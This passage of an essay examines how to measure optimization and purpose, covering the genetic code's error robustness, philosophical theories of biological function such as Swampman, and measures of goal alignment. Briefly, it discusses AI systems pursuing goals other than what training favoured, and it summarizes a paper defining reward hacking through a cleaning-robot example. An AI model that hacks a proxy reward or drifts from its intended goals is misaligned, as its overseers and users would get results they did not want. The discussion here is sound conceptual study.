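The lenses of a fly's eye form an almost perfect lattice, but the receptors in a human retina are scattered irregularly, in a pattern that differs from person to person. The strengths of a neuron's connections also vary widely between animals, even in invertebrates, where researchers can identify the same neuron in different individuals. If every small departure from the best arrangement did serious harm, it would be reasonable to conclude from this variation that nothing has tuned these parts.

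In *Optimization and variability can coexist*, Bauer, Bialek and colleagues (2025) calculated how much information about natural scenes 1,141 receptors in the retina would capture if arranged in a regular lattice or placed completely at random. The lattice always captured more, but over a wide range of conditions the random arrangements captured only a few percent less.

Irregular spacing would impair a fly's vision because each of its lenses fills the space between its neighbours, so some lenses would be much too narrow and others much too wide. In a human eye, all the receptors share one lens, so moving a receptor doesn't change how blurred the image is.

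Near the best arrangement, moving a distance x in a given direction lowers performance by about

loss = ½λx²

where λ now stands for the stiffness of that direction. A direction usually involves changing many parts at once, such as crowding receptors together in one area and spreading them out in another. If one direction is 10,000 times as stiff as another, we can move 100 times as far in the soft direction for the same loss. Bauer and colleagues found soft directions in every biological system they examined, including the genes that mark out positions in a fly embryo and the neurons that produce a crab's feeding rhythm. In a simulated network of 100 neurons, the stiffness varied by a factor of about 100,000. Having many parts isn't enough to produce this pattern, though. A network trained to sort images with random labels didn't show it.

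Variation among an organism's parts isn't evidence against optimization. Bauer and colleagues say that a theory of nearly optimal systems even predicts it. That is true if nothing else constrains the parts, but we would also expect variation if nothing had optimized them, so variation alone isn't evidence either way. Finding that the parts vary a lot in soft directions and very little in stiff ones would be better evidence of optimization.

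Soft directions weaken some evidence for optimization too. Suppose a real retina captures 97% of the information that the best one would, but half of all retinas with randomly placed receptors do at least as well. The real retina's optimization power is then only one bit, so we can't use the positions of its receptors as evidence of optimization. The eye as a whole still doesn't work by luck, since most random arrangements of its tissues wouldn't form an image.

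### One code in a million

The genetic code shows how much such a result can depend on the alternatives. Cells make proteins by reading genetic instructions three letters at a time. The four letters can form 64 triplets, called codons. In nearly all organisms, 61 of them stand for the same 20 amino acids, the building blocks of proteins, and the other three mean "stop". If a cell misreads a letter, it may insert the wrong amino acid, but this usually does less harm if the wrong one is chemically similar to the right one. Codons that differ by one letter tend to stand for similar amino acids.

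Freeland and Hurst (1998), in *The Genetic Code Is One in a Million*, measured how well the code limits the damage. They gave each amino acid a number called its polar requirement, which reflects how it interacts with water. The cost of a code is the average, over every possible single-letter error, of

w × (p − p′)²

where p and p′ are the polar requirements of the right and wrong amino acids and w is the weight given to that error. They left out errors that turn a codon into a stop or a stop into a codon. To make alternative codes, they kept the groups of codons that share an amino acid and shuffled the 20 amino acids among them. There are 20!, or about 2.4 × 10¹⁸, ways to do this.

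When every error had the same weight, 114 out of a million random codes beat the natural one, for a score of 13.1 bits. But some errors are more common than others, so Freeland and Hurst used the limited laboratory data available to weight them. They gave errors in the third letter the most weight and errors in the second letter the least. In the first two letters, they also gave more weight to *transitions*, which swap A with G or C with U. The natural code then had a weighted error of 2.63, compared with an average of 7.63 for the random codes. Only one of the million random codes did better, at 2.61, which raises the score to 19.9 bits.

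One success in a million gives only a rough estimate of the rate. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about one in 40 million to one in 180,000, which would put the score between 17.5 and 25.3 bits. The weights are also uncertain. Freeland and Hurst asked for better data, and *On the efficiency of the genetic code after frameshift mutations* (2018) calls their figures rather crude.

Freeland and Hurst had another reason to suspect selection. They took 15 random codes that beat the natural one when all errors had equal weight, and then gave transitions at least three times the weight of other errors. Only one of the 15 still beat the natural code, which therefore seems to suit the errors that cells make. Freeland and Hurst thought it less likely that the errors had come to suit the code, because the biases in the errors probably follow from simple chemistry.

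### Changing the alternatives and the cost

Omachi, Saito and Furusawa (2023), in *Rare-event sampling analysis uncovers the fitness landscape of the genetic code*, used the same kind of cost but allowed far more alternatives. Almost any codon could stand for any amino acid, as long as all 20 appeared and the stop codons stayed where they were, which gives about 10⁷⁹ codes. None of the 10¹⁰ codes they drew at random beat the natural code. They then used a search that changes one codon at a time and favours codes with rare costs, so that it visits good and bad codes about equally often, and they corrected for this bias afterwards. They estimate that one code in 10²⁰ beats the natural one, which is equivalent to 66.4 bits.

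The extra 46 bits come entirely from the new alternatives. Most of these scatter an amino acid's codons around the table, so that nearly every misreading changes the protein. Omachi and colleagues defend including them because the rare natural variants of the code often differ in only one or a few codons, so the groups can't be completely fixed. But cells naturally tolerate mismatches in the third letter, which could have grouped many codons together without any selection for robustness. The 66 bits therefore probably include some order that didn't require optimization.

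The result also depends on how similarity between amino acids is measured. Massey (2015), in *Genetic Code Evolution Reveals the Neutral Emergence of Mutational Robustness*, reports that the natural code beats 99.7% of random codes when the measure is based on chemical properties, and 98.6% when it is based on experiments on how replacing an amino acid affects a protein's activity. These results correspond to only 8.4 and 6.2 bits. Massey also warns against measuring similarity by how often amino acids have replaced each other during evolution. Such replacements happen more often between amino acids whose codons differ by one letter, so this measure partly reflects the natural code and makes it look better.

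A penalty based only on errors is also lowest for an absurd code, in which every codon stands for the same amino acid. Omachi and colleagues rule this out by requiring the code to include all 20 amino acids. Seo, Tlusty and Jo (2026), in *The genetic code at the balance point of error and demand*, add a second penalty, which is high when an amino acid's share of the codons differs from its share of the organism's proteins. Using data from 28 species, they find that the natural code is close to the best available compromise between the two penalties.

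They also compared the standard genetic code with all 1,159 codes that differ from it in a single codon. If the harm of an error is proportional to the difference in polar requirement, none of these codes makes errors less harmful overall once transitions in the third letter have a weight above about 4.2. Realistic weights are about 4.9 to 8.1, if misreadings are biased in the same way as mutations. If the harm grows with the square of the difference, as Freeland and Hurst assumed, the weight would have to exceed 214 for the same to be true, which is implausible.

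Seo and colleagues conclude that the proportional cost is a better model of what selection penalized. They may be right, but we can't choose a cost because it makes the code optimal and then count the code's optimality as evidence. *Evolution of the genetic code* (2007), by contrast, reports that a series of simple swaps between amino acids would make the standard code more robust. Novozhilov and Koonin (2009), in *Exceptional error minimization in putative primordial genetic codes*, describe it as "highly albeit not optimally robust", which fits the evidence better than calling it the best possible code.

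### A robust code without selection for robustness

Massey argues that the code's robustness may be a by-product of how it grew. Early codes probably used fewer amino acids. When a cell copied the molecules that match an amino acid to its codons, the copy could come to handle a new amino acid. Because it was a copy, it would tend to match a similar amino acid to related codons. Similar amino acids would then end up with similar codons even if robustness made no difference to survival.

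Massey simulated this process with different rules for how similar a new amino acid had to be, generating 10,000 codes under each rule. Under some rules, more than 18% of the codes beat the natural one on the protein-activity measure, and more than 25% beat it on the chemical measure. When the simulation always added the most similar amino acid available, the resulting code beat the natural one on both measures.

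| Alternatives | How harm is measured | Share that beat the natural code | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amino acids shuffled among existing groups | Polar requirement, all errors equal | 114 in a million | 13.1 |
| Amino acids shuffled among existing groups | Polar requirement, common errors count more | 1 in a million | 19.9 |
| Almost any assignment of codons | Polar requirement, common errors count more | 1 in 10²⁰ | 66.4 |
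| Random codes | Effect on protein activity | 1.4% | 6.2 |
| Codes grown by copying, under the most favourable rules | Effect on protein activity | More than 18% | Less than 2.5 |

Massey adds that selection could not easily have produced a better code. Changing a codon's meaning alters every protein whose gene contains it, and the damage would probably outweigh a small gain in robustness.

The simulations show that a code can become this robust without selection for robustness, just as waves can sort pebbles by size, but not that it happened this way. Nobody knows the route the early code took, and the most striking percentages hold only under some of the rules. Growth by copying might also explain why the code suits the errors cells make. In Massey's simulations, the second letter acquires a meaning first and the third letter last, so errors in the third letter, which are the most common,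 would tend to be the mildest.

*Frozen Accident Pushing 50* (2017) points out that comparing the natural code with rearranged versions is a valid way to measure its robustness but doesn't show what made it robust. The explanations can also be combined, since selection could have refined a code that copying had already made fairly robust.

### Estimating how strongly something is optimized

With enough data, a test can detect a degree of optimization too slight to matter to the organism. Młynarski, Hledík and colleagues (2021), in *Statistical analysis and optimality of neural systems*, therefore estimate how strong it is. They describe a system by its parameters θ, choose a utility function U, and assume that the probability of finding particular parameters is

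P(θ) = exp(βU(θ)) / Z

This is the exponential model used earlier for the traveller's mistakes, with a baseline that makes every setting equally likely. Here, β measures how tightly the parameters cluster around the best settings. The researchers find the β that makes the data most probable and test whether it fits significantly better than β = 0. If the data are too sparse to determine the parameters, they average over all possible parameter values, weighting each by how well it fits the data.

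Doubling every utility would halve β, so they convert the result to a scale where 0 is the average utility of random settings and 1 is the highest attainable utility.

The researchers applied the method to 250 neurons from the visual cortex of macaques. Each neuron responds to a particular pattern of light and dark. According to one theory, these patterns make the neurons' responses *sparse*, meaning that a neuron is nearly silent most of the time and occasionally responds strongly, which may save energy. The researchers generated a million random patterns and counted a neuron as passing if its pattern gave sparser responses than 95% of them. If nothing had optimized the patterns, 12 or 13 neurons should have passed, but 204 did.

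The neurons' average sparseness was higher than that of 99.6% of the random patterns, equivalent to about 8 bits, but it was only 0.69 on the scale from 0 to 1. Most random patterns score poorly, so a pattern can beat nearly all of them and still have plenty of room for improvement. The neurons fell into three groups, with 135 scoring about 0.94, 95 about 0.52, and 20 close to 0. The low scorers may serve some other goal, or the population may work better if some of its neurons aren't sparse. Młynarski and colleagues present the analysis as a demonstration of the method, not as a definitive claim about the visual cortex.

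The method can also provide evidence against a goal. The researchers tested whether 117 cells from rats' retinas save effort by signalling only what couldn't be predicted from the recent past, and the cells scored 0.85. When the researchers tested whether the same cells transmitted as much information as possible about the light at each moment, the best estimate of β was negative, which means the cells tended not to have the settings that would have served that goal.

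The cells score 0.85 when each is compared with the best response at its own timescale, but 0.74 when compared with the best response at any timescale. Młynarski and colleagues warn that the more freedom we allow in the utility function, the easier it is to call a system optimal. If we allowed any utility function, we could only work out which one the system would be maximizing if it were optimal, and couldn't test whether it was.

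Fitting a few parameters to the data weakens the test less when there is enough data. In the worm *C. elegans*, the researchers tested whether neurons sit where they need the least wiring to reach the muscles they control. They didn't know how quickly the penalty for a connection grows with its length, so they estimated that from the data as well. The penalty grew roughly as the length to the power 1.6, and the neurons scored above 0.9. Adjusting a single exponent couldn't easily have made the predictions fit the positions of 126 neurons so closely.

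## Whether purpose comes from history or from present form

Even if a worm's neurons sit exactly where they need the least wiring, they might have ended up there for a reason other than saving wiring. Philosophers disagree about whether that would change what the neurons' positions are for. Some think a thing's purpose depends on its history. They look for its *original purpose*, the goal or selected effect that explains why it exists or has its form. Others consider only what the thing is like, or what it does, now. Wentworth is closer to the second group, because he infers the driftwood's apparent goal from how the pieces fit, regardless of who or what shaped them.

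The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Notions in Biology* (1996) lists three things that philosophers usually want from an account of biological function. The account should help to explain something. It should distinguish functions from lucky benefits, such as a nose's usefulness for holding up glasses. It should also allow for malfunction, so that a heart that can't pump still counts as a heart, though a defective one.

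### The effect that explains why a thing is there

In 1973, Larry Wright proposed that the function of X is Z if X is there because it does Z, and Z is a result of X's being there. By this definition, the heart's function is to pump blood, because that is why animals have hearts. Its thumping sound is not its function, even though doctors find it useful.

Robert Cummins objected that a heart can't pump until it exists, so its pumping can't explain why it exists. *Functional Analysis and Etiology* quotes this argument and answers it by appealing to history. You have a heart because your ancestors' hearts pumped, which kept your ancestors alive long enough to pass on the genes that build hearts.

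In a more awkward case from Christopher Boorse, a scientist is working with a hose that carries poisonous gas when it springs a leak, and the gas knocks him out before he can mend it. The leak is still there because it releases gas, so Wright's definition absurdly makes releasing gas the leak's function. Godfrey-Smith (1993), in *Functions*, adapts another of Boorse's examples, in which a small rock in a fast stream holds up a larger one. Without the larger rock, the current would wash the small one away, so Wright's definition makes holding up the larger rock the small rock's function.

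### The effect that selection favoured

Ruth Millikan and Karen Neander avoid these cases by requiring a history of selection. In the version Buller states, a trait has the function of producing an effect if, at some point in evolutionary history, the trait was selected for because it had produced that effect. The leak and the rock have no functions because neither descends from earlier leaks or rocks that did the same thing. We may still disagree about whether to describe the effect in terms of, for example, the frog's food or small dark moving things.

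Under the historical account, a heart valve that has leaked since birth still has the function of stopping blood from flowing backwards, because the valves of its owner's ancestors did that. Millikan, in *In Defense of Proper Functions*, stresses that a device can have a function it is unable to perform. Fertilizing eggs is the function of sperm even though most sperm never do it.

Paul Davies argues that the account can't allow for malfunction after all. If a thing is a valve only because it does what valves do, a flap that can't do this isn't a valve, so it can't be a faulty valve. Ema Sullivan-Bissett responds by classifying traits partly by their structure, so the flap can count as a valve because of how it is built.

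Another objection is that William Harvey worked out what the heart does more than two centuries before Darwin published his theory, so he can't have meant that selection favoured hearts for pumping. Millikan replies that she is defining a theoretical term of modern biology, not reporting what people have always meant. People talked about water long before they knew it was made of hydrogen and oxygen. This is a good defence of her definition, but Harvey's success shows that we can often discover what an organ is for without knowing how it arose.

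Joshua Christie and colleagues argued in 2022 that a trait may be helpful when rare and harmful when common, so a single beneficial effect may not explain why it persists under selection. Samir Okasha replied that the problem may be less severe if populations usually reach a stable balance.

### A man made by lightning

In a thought experiment Donald Davidson introduced in 1987, lightning strikes a dead tree in a swamp while he is standing nearby. It destroys his body and, by coincidence, turns the tree into an exact physical copy of him, called Swampman. Swampman's heart pumps as well as Davidson's did, but he has no ancestors and therefore no history of selection, so on the selected-effects account his heart isn't for anything.

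Davidson was more interested in whether Swampman could have thoughts. Millikan, who had described a similar duplicate in 1984, accepts the conclusion about organs too. She writes in *On Swampkinds* that his organs function neither properly nor improperly, except relative to somebody's interests. If his brain would make good soup for cannibals, she says, that is as much its function as thinking.

Millikan contrasts the dispute over Swampman with William James's story about campers who argued over whether someone had gone around a squirrel that always kept the tree between them. The answer to the campers' question depends only on what "around" means, but she thinks the Swampman dispute is about more than the word "function", because science relies on things being alike for a reason. A student can learn about frogs by dissecting one frog because frogs inherited copies of the same genes, and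 selection keeps removing harmful changes. We can learn about Swampman from Davidson because their bodies are identical, but no common cause makes Swampman resemble the rest of us.

That seems right, but a cardiologist who knew what had happened could still treat Swampman using an ordinary textbook. On Millikan's account, there is no standard for how Swampman's heart ought to work. If Davidson had a leaky valve, Swampman has one too, but only Davidson's was malfunctioning. Millikan can say that the leak is bad for Swampman, who presumably wants to stay alive, but it is odd for two identical leaks to differ in this way.

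Some philosophers reply that Swampman is fictional, while their theory concerns real organisms. Peters (2014) argues in *Teleosemantics, Swampman, and Strong Representationalism* that this reply fails to defend theories that explain mental representation by selection, because the objection doesn't need a fictional creature. A milder version of the problem arises for functions whenever a useful mutation appears. The first animal to carry it may survive because of the new trait, although selection hasn't yet favoured the trait for anything. It is reasonable to call one mutation's effect a lucky benefit rather than a function, but harder to say the same of a whole working body.

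### Learning and self-maintenance

Godfrey-Smith points out that requiring ancestors also excludes some things that seem to have functions. For example, someone can learn to use an inner signal to guide their movements without having inherited that signal. Justin Garson's *generalized selected effects* account therefore counts differences in survival as well as in reproduction. As a child's brain develops, some connections between neurons last and others wither. If a connection lasts because it helps the child recognize faces, then helping the child recognize faces is its function. Swampman's brain could acquire functions this way as he learned, but his heart couldn't, because it has nothing to compete with.

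Hard pebbles also outlast soft ones on a beach, so Garson needs to explain why hardness isn't a pebble's function. He limits his account to populations whose members affect one another's chances of lasting or reproducing. Brain connections can compete in this way, but pebbles mostly wear down independently of one another.

On *organizational* accounts, a part instead has a function if it helps maintain a complex system that in turn maintains the part. The heart pumps blood to the rest of the body and to its own muscle, which would otherwise die. Swampman's heart does this too, so it has a function almost as soon as he comes into existence. But a mother's milk maintains her baby's body rather than her own, so it would seem to have no function on this account. Defenders can treat the self-maintaining system as extending across generations, but Marc Artiga and Manolo Martínez argue that this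 makes the account historical, like Wright's.

### What a part adds to a larger system

Cummins thought that earlier philosophers had misunderstood what functions explain and had relied on assumptions that nobody had systematically defended. In his view, a part's function explains how a larger system does something, not why the part is there. For example, valves help the heart pump, and pumping helps the body deliver oxygen. The same explanation applies to Swampman, even though he has no evolutionary history.

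But the system's activity doesn't have to be good for anyone. Blood vessels help a tumour grow and spread, so on this account they have a function in that process. The Stanford Encyclopedia notes that some people consider this a virtue of the account, while others think it departs too far from how biologists normally talk. The account is useful to a doctor deciding which part of a disease to attack, but it doesn't explain what the body's parts are supposed to do.

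Philip Kitcher counts accidental contributions as functions too. Suppose a screw falls into a machine and happens to connect two parts that the designer hadn't realized needed connecting. On his view, the screw has the function of connecting them, because it helps a designed system meet the demands on it. Godfrey-Smith tests this idea on fruit flies. Heat makes them develop faster and end up smaller, while dry air favours large flies, which lose water less easily. In one Middle Eastern population, the hot places are humid, so the small flies that heat produces are safe. Around Puerto Rico, the hot places are dry, so the same chemistry makes flies small even though they need to be large to retain water.

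As Godfrey-Smith reads Kitcher, the chemistry of the first population has the function of adjusting the flies' size to the climate. Godfrey-Smith disagrees, because the chemistry follows inevitably from how the flies' bodies work, and those flies are just lucky. In Cummins's sense, the chemistry does have a function, because it contributes to the flies' ability to survive dry air. Godfrey-Smith concludes that we should keep both concepts, one for explaining why a part is there and one for explaining how a system works. The distinction also helps with Swampman, whose heart has a function in the second sense but not in the first.

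Cummins doesn't try to account for malfunction. On his account, if a valve can't stop blood from flowing backwards, it doesn't have that function. Godfrey-Smith thinks the account can allow for faulty valves if we compare them with valves that work. However, if a new disease damaged everyone's valves, none would be faulty by this comparison. The selected-effects account doesn't have this problem, because our ancestors' valves worked.

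### Contraception and the first source of purpose

Philosophers who base purpose on evolution want to know how something can acquire a purpose if nothing with a purpose produced it. Wentworth says he is asking a different question, which is what a thing looks optimized for. He warns that always going back to the first source of purpose leads to mistakes. For example, natural selection produced people, and people invented condoms, but it would be wrong to conclude that condoms are ultimately for spreading their users' genes.

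Wentworth is thinking of AI systems that pursue something other than what their training favoured. If we defined a system's purpose as whatever its training favoured, such a failure would be impossible. The same definition would imply that people who plan to have no children still have reproduction as their purpose, because selection favoured it.

Wentworth's account gives the right answer for a condom. "Made to keep sperm from reaching an egg" explains its shape and why it has no holes, while "made to spread genes" explains neither. But a historical account doesn't have to trace purpose back to the first source. Factories keep making condoms because earlier ones prevented pregnancy, so Wright's definition gives the same answer. Millikan allows for *derived* functions, which a product gets from whatever produced it, such as a person with an aim. Wentworth's example therefore counts only against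 historical accounts that go back to the first source.

We also need history to describe the departures that concern him. We can say that people who use contraception have departed from what selection favoured only if we know what it favoured and what they want now.

Swampman shows that something can have an apparent goal without an original purpose. His heart is well described as optimized for pumping, although nothing optimized it. A doctor who examined him without knowing that lightning created him would reasonably but falsely conclude that he had parents.

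### What counts as a failure

Leaving out history makes some failures hard to recognize, though not all. Suppose Anna asks a locksmith to copy her door key, which takes 16.6 bits to describe, like the earlier five-cut key. If the machine gets one cut wrong, we can describe the new key as Anna's key with one mistake. Given Anna's key, that takes only about 5.5 bits: 2.3 to say which cut is wrong and 3.2 to say which of the nine other depths it has. The new key's form therefore shows both what it was for and how it failed.

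But suppose the locksmith accidentally copies the neighbour's key instead of Anna's. The new key works perfectly in the neighbour's door. Only someone who knew what Anna had asked for could call it a failed copy of her key.

If a valve is damaged badly enough, we can no longer infer its purpose from its present form. Suppose it takes 100 bits to state the goal of keeping blood flowing one way, and knowing this goal saves 300 bits in describing a healthy valve, for a net saving of 200. If a small tear takes 50 bits to describe, the net saving is still 150. But if disease has deformed the valve so badly that knowing the goal saves only 80 bits, including the goal makes the whole description 20 bits longer. The valve then no longer looks optimized for one-way flow, so we can't say it has failed at that, even though it has failed more completely than the torn valve.

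Wentworth could reply that we should describe many valves together. Across 1,000 valves, stating the goal takes only a tenth of a bit per valve, so the goal is worth stating even for the ruined one. This is a good reply, but we need a reason to group the ruined valve with the others. If its shape no longer provides one, we have to use where it is or how it grew, and so rely partly on its history again.

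### Feathers and paint tins

A thing's use can also change. Feathers may have first spread because they helped animals attract mates, then helped keep them warm, and later helped them fly. Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba called this kind of change *exaptation*. If we count every effect that selection ever favoured, a flight feather has all three functions. Godfrey-Smith avoids this by counting only the effects that have kept a trait in the population during recent selection.

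Critics object that "recent" is vague. If a bird's ancestors stopped flying 1,000 generations ago, it isn't obvious whether its wing feathers are still for flight. But other biological concepts also have vague boundaries, and the rule is clear for most birds that fly.

The apparent goal of a feather often changes too, because selection reshapes feathers for their new use. Flight feathers and down look different largely because of what each does now. A screwdriver kept only for opening paint tins hasn't changed shape, so its apparent goal is still to turn screws. Wright's definition gives two answers, because the screwdriver exists to turn screws but is in the paint cupboard to open tins. If its owner bent the tip to fit under lids, its form would show the new purpose as well.

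### Beer's saying

Stafford Beer, a British management consultant, went further than Wentworth in setting aside what makers intended. He wrote in a 1979 book that the purpose of a system is what it does. In a lecture published as *What is cybernetics?* (Beer, 2002), he called this "bald fact" and a better place to start than assumptions about people's good intentions. He gave the example of a car company that moved spare parts between garages so slowly that, from his point of view as a customer, the system's purpose was to not supply them. He admitted that such examples could be absurd, but thought they supported his view that observers attribute purposes to systems.

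Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist and blogger, attacked the saying in 2025. He pointed out that a hospital's purpose isn't to cure only two thirds of its cancer patients just because that is how many it cures, and that the purpose of New York's buses isn't to emit carbon dioxide. Taken literally, the saying turns failures and side effects into purposes, so the purpose of a leaking valve would be to leak. Dash (2024), in *Systems*, comes close to accepting this, recommending that we first assume that "the machine is never broken".

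The saying also has two milder readings, according to nelhage (2025). Some people use it to mean that we should study what a system does instead of what it is supposed to do. Others mean that if a system keeps doing harm, somebody may want it to. In nelhage's view, the first is close to a truism, and the second is useful but easy to overuse. In the follow-up *Highlights From The Comments On POSIWID*, Alexander agrees that repeated failure can be a reason to suspect a hidden purpose. But a system may also fail because its task is difficult or because several groups are working against one another, and the saying doesn't help us tell which explanation is right.

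Reddy offers a better defence in *Come On Scott Alexander, Obviously The Purpose Of A System Is Sometimes*. Goals belong to people, and an institution's founders, leaders and staff may all have different goals, so we can't simply equate its purpose with somebody's goal. Reddy thinks we can often infer the purpose from the results if the institution could get different results by changing its rules. For example, a civil service that rewards caution is slow because of how it works, while a hospital loses patients largely because cancer is hard to cure.

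This seems right, but it means asking what a system would do in other circumstances as well as what it does now. Alexander makes a similar point when he imagines suggesting policies to the hospital. The hospital would probably adopt a cheap, easy policy that raised the cure rate. If the rate were about to rise to 70%, nobody would agree to push it back down to 66%. This resembles Powers's test for a controlled variable, and it shows that the hospital is trying to cure people even though it often fails.

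Leah Libresco Sargeant suggested a related test: whether a system would give up the bad effect if it could keep the good one. Bus companies would presumably accept equally good buses without the emissions. Alexander likes the test but doubts it always has an answer. If a charity's donors would stop paying its chief executive but the chief executive would object, the charity may not have a single purpose. He also describes groups in San Francisco that build homeless shelters and others that oppose forcing people into them. Their efforts may partly cancel out, but treating them as one system whose purpose is to preserve homelessness would hide what each group is doing.

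We can sometimes recognize failure from present behaviour alone, if we can see how a system responds when circumstances change. A ruined valve on a laboratory bench doesn't respond to anything, so to recognize that it has failed we need to know its history, or at least what similar valves do.

### Four test cases

The table shows how each account applies to the examples. Under Wright's definition, Swampman's heart gains a function after a while, because its pumping supplies its own muscle with oxygen and so helps explain why the heart is still there.

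| Account | Driftwood sphere | Swampman's heart | Faulty valve | Contraceptive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wright | Forming a sphere, if that explains the shapes of the pieces | Pumping, once this has kept the heart alive | One-way flow, if we count what earlier valves did | Preventing pregnancy |
| Millikan and Neander | Forming a sphere, if a maker intended it | None | One-way flow, at which it fails | Preventing pregnancy, through its makers' aims |
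| Garson | Forming a sphere, if competing pieces lasted because they fitted | None | One-way flow, at which it fails | Preventing pregnancy, if that is why the design lasted |
| Cummins | Each piece helps hold the sphere together | Pumping | Not one-way flow, if it can no longer help with that | Preventing pregnancy |
| Organizational | None | Pumping | One-way flow, as far as it still helps | None by itself |
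| Wentworth | Forming a sphere, whatever shaped it | Pumping | One-way flow, unless the damage hides it | Preventing pregnancy |

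## What it is for one goal to be aligned with another

The last step of Wentworth's recipe is to compare a thing's apparent goal with some other goal. He says the biggest gap in his essay is that it doesn't explain what makes two goals aligned. People also use "aligned" for three different comparisons, and a single thermostat can do badly on all of them.

Suppose a manufacturer means to set its thermostats to 20 degrees, but a fault leaves one at 17. A family who are comfortable at 22 buy the faulty one for their sitting room. In mild weather the room stays at 17. On freezing nights the room falls to 15, even though the heater runs constantly.

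| What we compare | In the sitting room | Gap | What would close it |
|---|---|---|---|
| The apparent goal with what the family want | 17 and 22 | 5 degrees | Turning the dial up |
| The apparent goal with what the maker intended | 17 and 20 | 3 degrees | Correcting the factory setting |
| Performance on a freezing night with the apparent goal | 15 and 17 | 2 degrees | A stronger heater |

Wentworth's recipe makes the first comparison. His worry about AI systems that pursue something other than what their training favoured concerns the second, where the answer depends on which theory of original purpose we accept. The third compares a goal with a result, but anyone who judges only by results will confuse it with the other two. Suppose a thermostat fails to hold its target on freezing nights, and a wine collector who wants the room at 15 degrees is pleased with the result. A stronger heater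 would make the room worse for the collector because the thermostat would then reach its target.

### Counting pairs

If two goals only rank outcomes, we can measure how aligned they are by counting the pairs of outcomes they rank the same way, subtracting the pairs they rank in opposite ways, and dividing by the total number of pairs. This gives a score from −1 to 1, which statisticians call Kendall's tau.

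Suppose the room could be at 13, 15, 17, 20 or 22 degrees, and each goal ranks temperatures by how close they are to its own target. The thermostat's goal and the family's rank four of the ten pairs alike and six in opposite ways, for a score of −0.2, so the thermostat looks slightly opposed to the family. But in winter an unheated room might also be at 5, 8 or 11 degrees. Both goals rank these temperatures in the same order and below all the others, so including them raises the agreement to 22 of 28 pairs and the score to 0.57. Because the score can change this much without any change in the goals, it doesn't mean much until we know which outcomes are possible and, preferably, how likely they are.

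A score of zero is also ambiguous, because two people may agree about half the pairs and disagree about the other half, or one of them may not care about any of the outcomes. Only the second case fits Wentworth's word "orthogonal", meaning neither helping nor hindering.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses a much stricter standard. It calls two goals *hackable* if they rank even one pair of options in opposite ways, because doing better on one goal could then mean doing worse on the other. Its example is a robot that can clean any combination of an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, for an owner who values the three rooms equally. If the robot's goal counts only the attic and the bedroom, the robot never prefers an option the owner considers worse. If the goal counts only the attic, the robot prefers cleaning just the attic to cleaning both other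 rooms, while the owner prefers the reverse. This is the only conflict among the 28 pairs of options, but it is enough to make the goals hackable.

Leaving out fine detail can be harmless too. If the rooms are worth 1, 1.5 and 2, a robot that treats them as equal never ranks two options incorrectly. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead of 2, the robot wrongly prefers the attic and bedroom together, worth 2.5, to the kitchen alone.

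Passing this test doesn't make a goal useful. A robot that is indifferent between all results never ranks two of them in the opposite order to its owner, but it has no reason to clean. Two goals can also each pass the test with a third goal and still fail it with each other. The indifferent robot's goal isn't hackable with the owner's goal or with a burglar's, but the owner's and the burglar's goals may be exact opposites.

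### The angle between two goals

Some goals are weighted sums. Suppose an employer values amounts a and b of two kinds of work at 3a + 4b. We can treat the weights as an arrow pointing 3 units across and 4 units up, and measure the angle between it and another goal's arrow. To find the cosine of the angle, we multiply the corresponding weights, add the results, and divide by the product of the arrows' lengths. For 3a + 4b and 4a + 3b, the cosine is (12 + 12)/(5 × 5), or 0.96.

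| Goal pursued | Cosine with 3a + 4b | Angle | Change in 3a + 4b when a and b change by the goal's own weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4a + 3b | 0.96 | 16° | +24 |
| 4a − 3b | 0 | 90° | 0 |
| −3a − 4b | −1 | 180° | −25 |

The first goal is closely aligned with the employer's, the second is orthogonal to it, and the third is opposed. Someone who pursues the second goal, 4a − 3b, by adding 4 units of a and removing 3 of b raises the employer's value by 12 and then lowers it by 12, for no net change.

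Baker (2002), in *Distortion and Risk in Optimal Incentive Contracts*, used this angle to study employers who can't pay directly for what they value and have to pay for something measurable instead. Kaarbøe and Olsen (2006), in *Distorted Performance Measures and Dynamic Incentives*, give the best bonus per unit of the measure as

bonus = |f||g| cos θ / (|g|² + rσ²)

Here f and g are the arrows for the employer's value and the measure, |f| and |g| are their lengths, r is the worker's dislike of risk, and σ² is how much luck affects the measure. The cost of effort is (a² + b²)/2.

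Suppose the worker doesn't mind risk, so r is 0. If the employer pays for 4a + 3b, the best bonus is 0.96, and she and the worker together gain 11.52. That is 92% of the 12.5 they would gain if she could pay for exactly what she values, and this proportion is the square of the cosine. For 4a − 3b, the best bonus is zero, so the measure is useless to her. For −3a − 4b, the best bonus is −1. Paying the worker to lower this measure recovers the full 12.5, so an exactly opposed measure is as useful as a perfect one to anyone who can reverse the payments.

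How well a measure suits a goal depends on what else is influencing the worker. A school may test its pupils but not pay teachers by the results, because doing so would lead them to teach to the test. Kaarbøe and Olsen point out that teachers may teach to the test anyway if good results help their careers. They also show that when workers have such career incentives, a distorted measure can be better than an aligned one. Suppose career hopes already make the worker do 4 units of b. A bonus for a alone, at 3 per unit, brings the worker's efforts to the ideal of 3 units of a and 4 of b, although that measure's cosine with the employer's value is only 0.6. With a perfectly aligned measure, the best bonus achieves only 77% as much, because it also pays for b, which the worker already does enough of.

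Schnedler (2006), in *Task Difficulty, Performance Measure Characteristics, and the Trade-Off*, objects that the angle doesn't account for how difficult each task is. If the worker dislikes risk and the measures compared are equally free of noise, a perfectly aligned measure is best only when all tasks are equally difficult and don't affect one another. For example, if task *b* is ten times as difficult as task *a* and there is a fair amount of risk, the best measure can give *a* about four times the weight of *b*, although the employer values *b* more. In extreme cases, the best measure is almost orthogonal to the employer's goal. Schnedler (2008), in *When Is It Foolish to Reward for A While Benefiting from B?*, concludes that the best measure gives extra weight to tasks the worker finds easy.

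Difficulty matters partly because the angle depends on the units. If we record a in minutes instead of hours, its weights shrink by a factor of 60, and the cosine between 3a + 4b and 4a − 3b falls from 0 to −0.999, so two orthogonal goals now look almost opposite. The angle is meaningful only when we have a reason to treat one unit of a as equivalent to one unit of b, for example that they take the same effort.

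### Removing what doesn't matter

Before comparing utility functions, we have to remove differences that don't affect preferences. The traveller's utilities for Amsterdam, Bangkok and Cardiff were 0, 3/4 and 1, and an equivalent set was 1, 4 and 5. The straight-line distance between these two sets is 5.25, even though they represent the same preferences. If we instead divide the original utilities by 100 and compare the results with their negatives, the distance is only 0.025, but the preferences are opposite.

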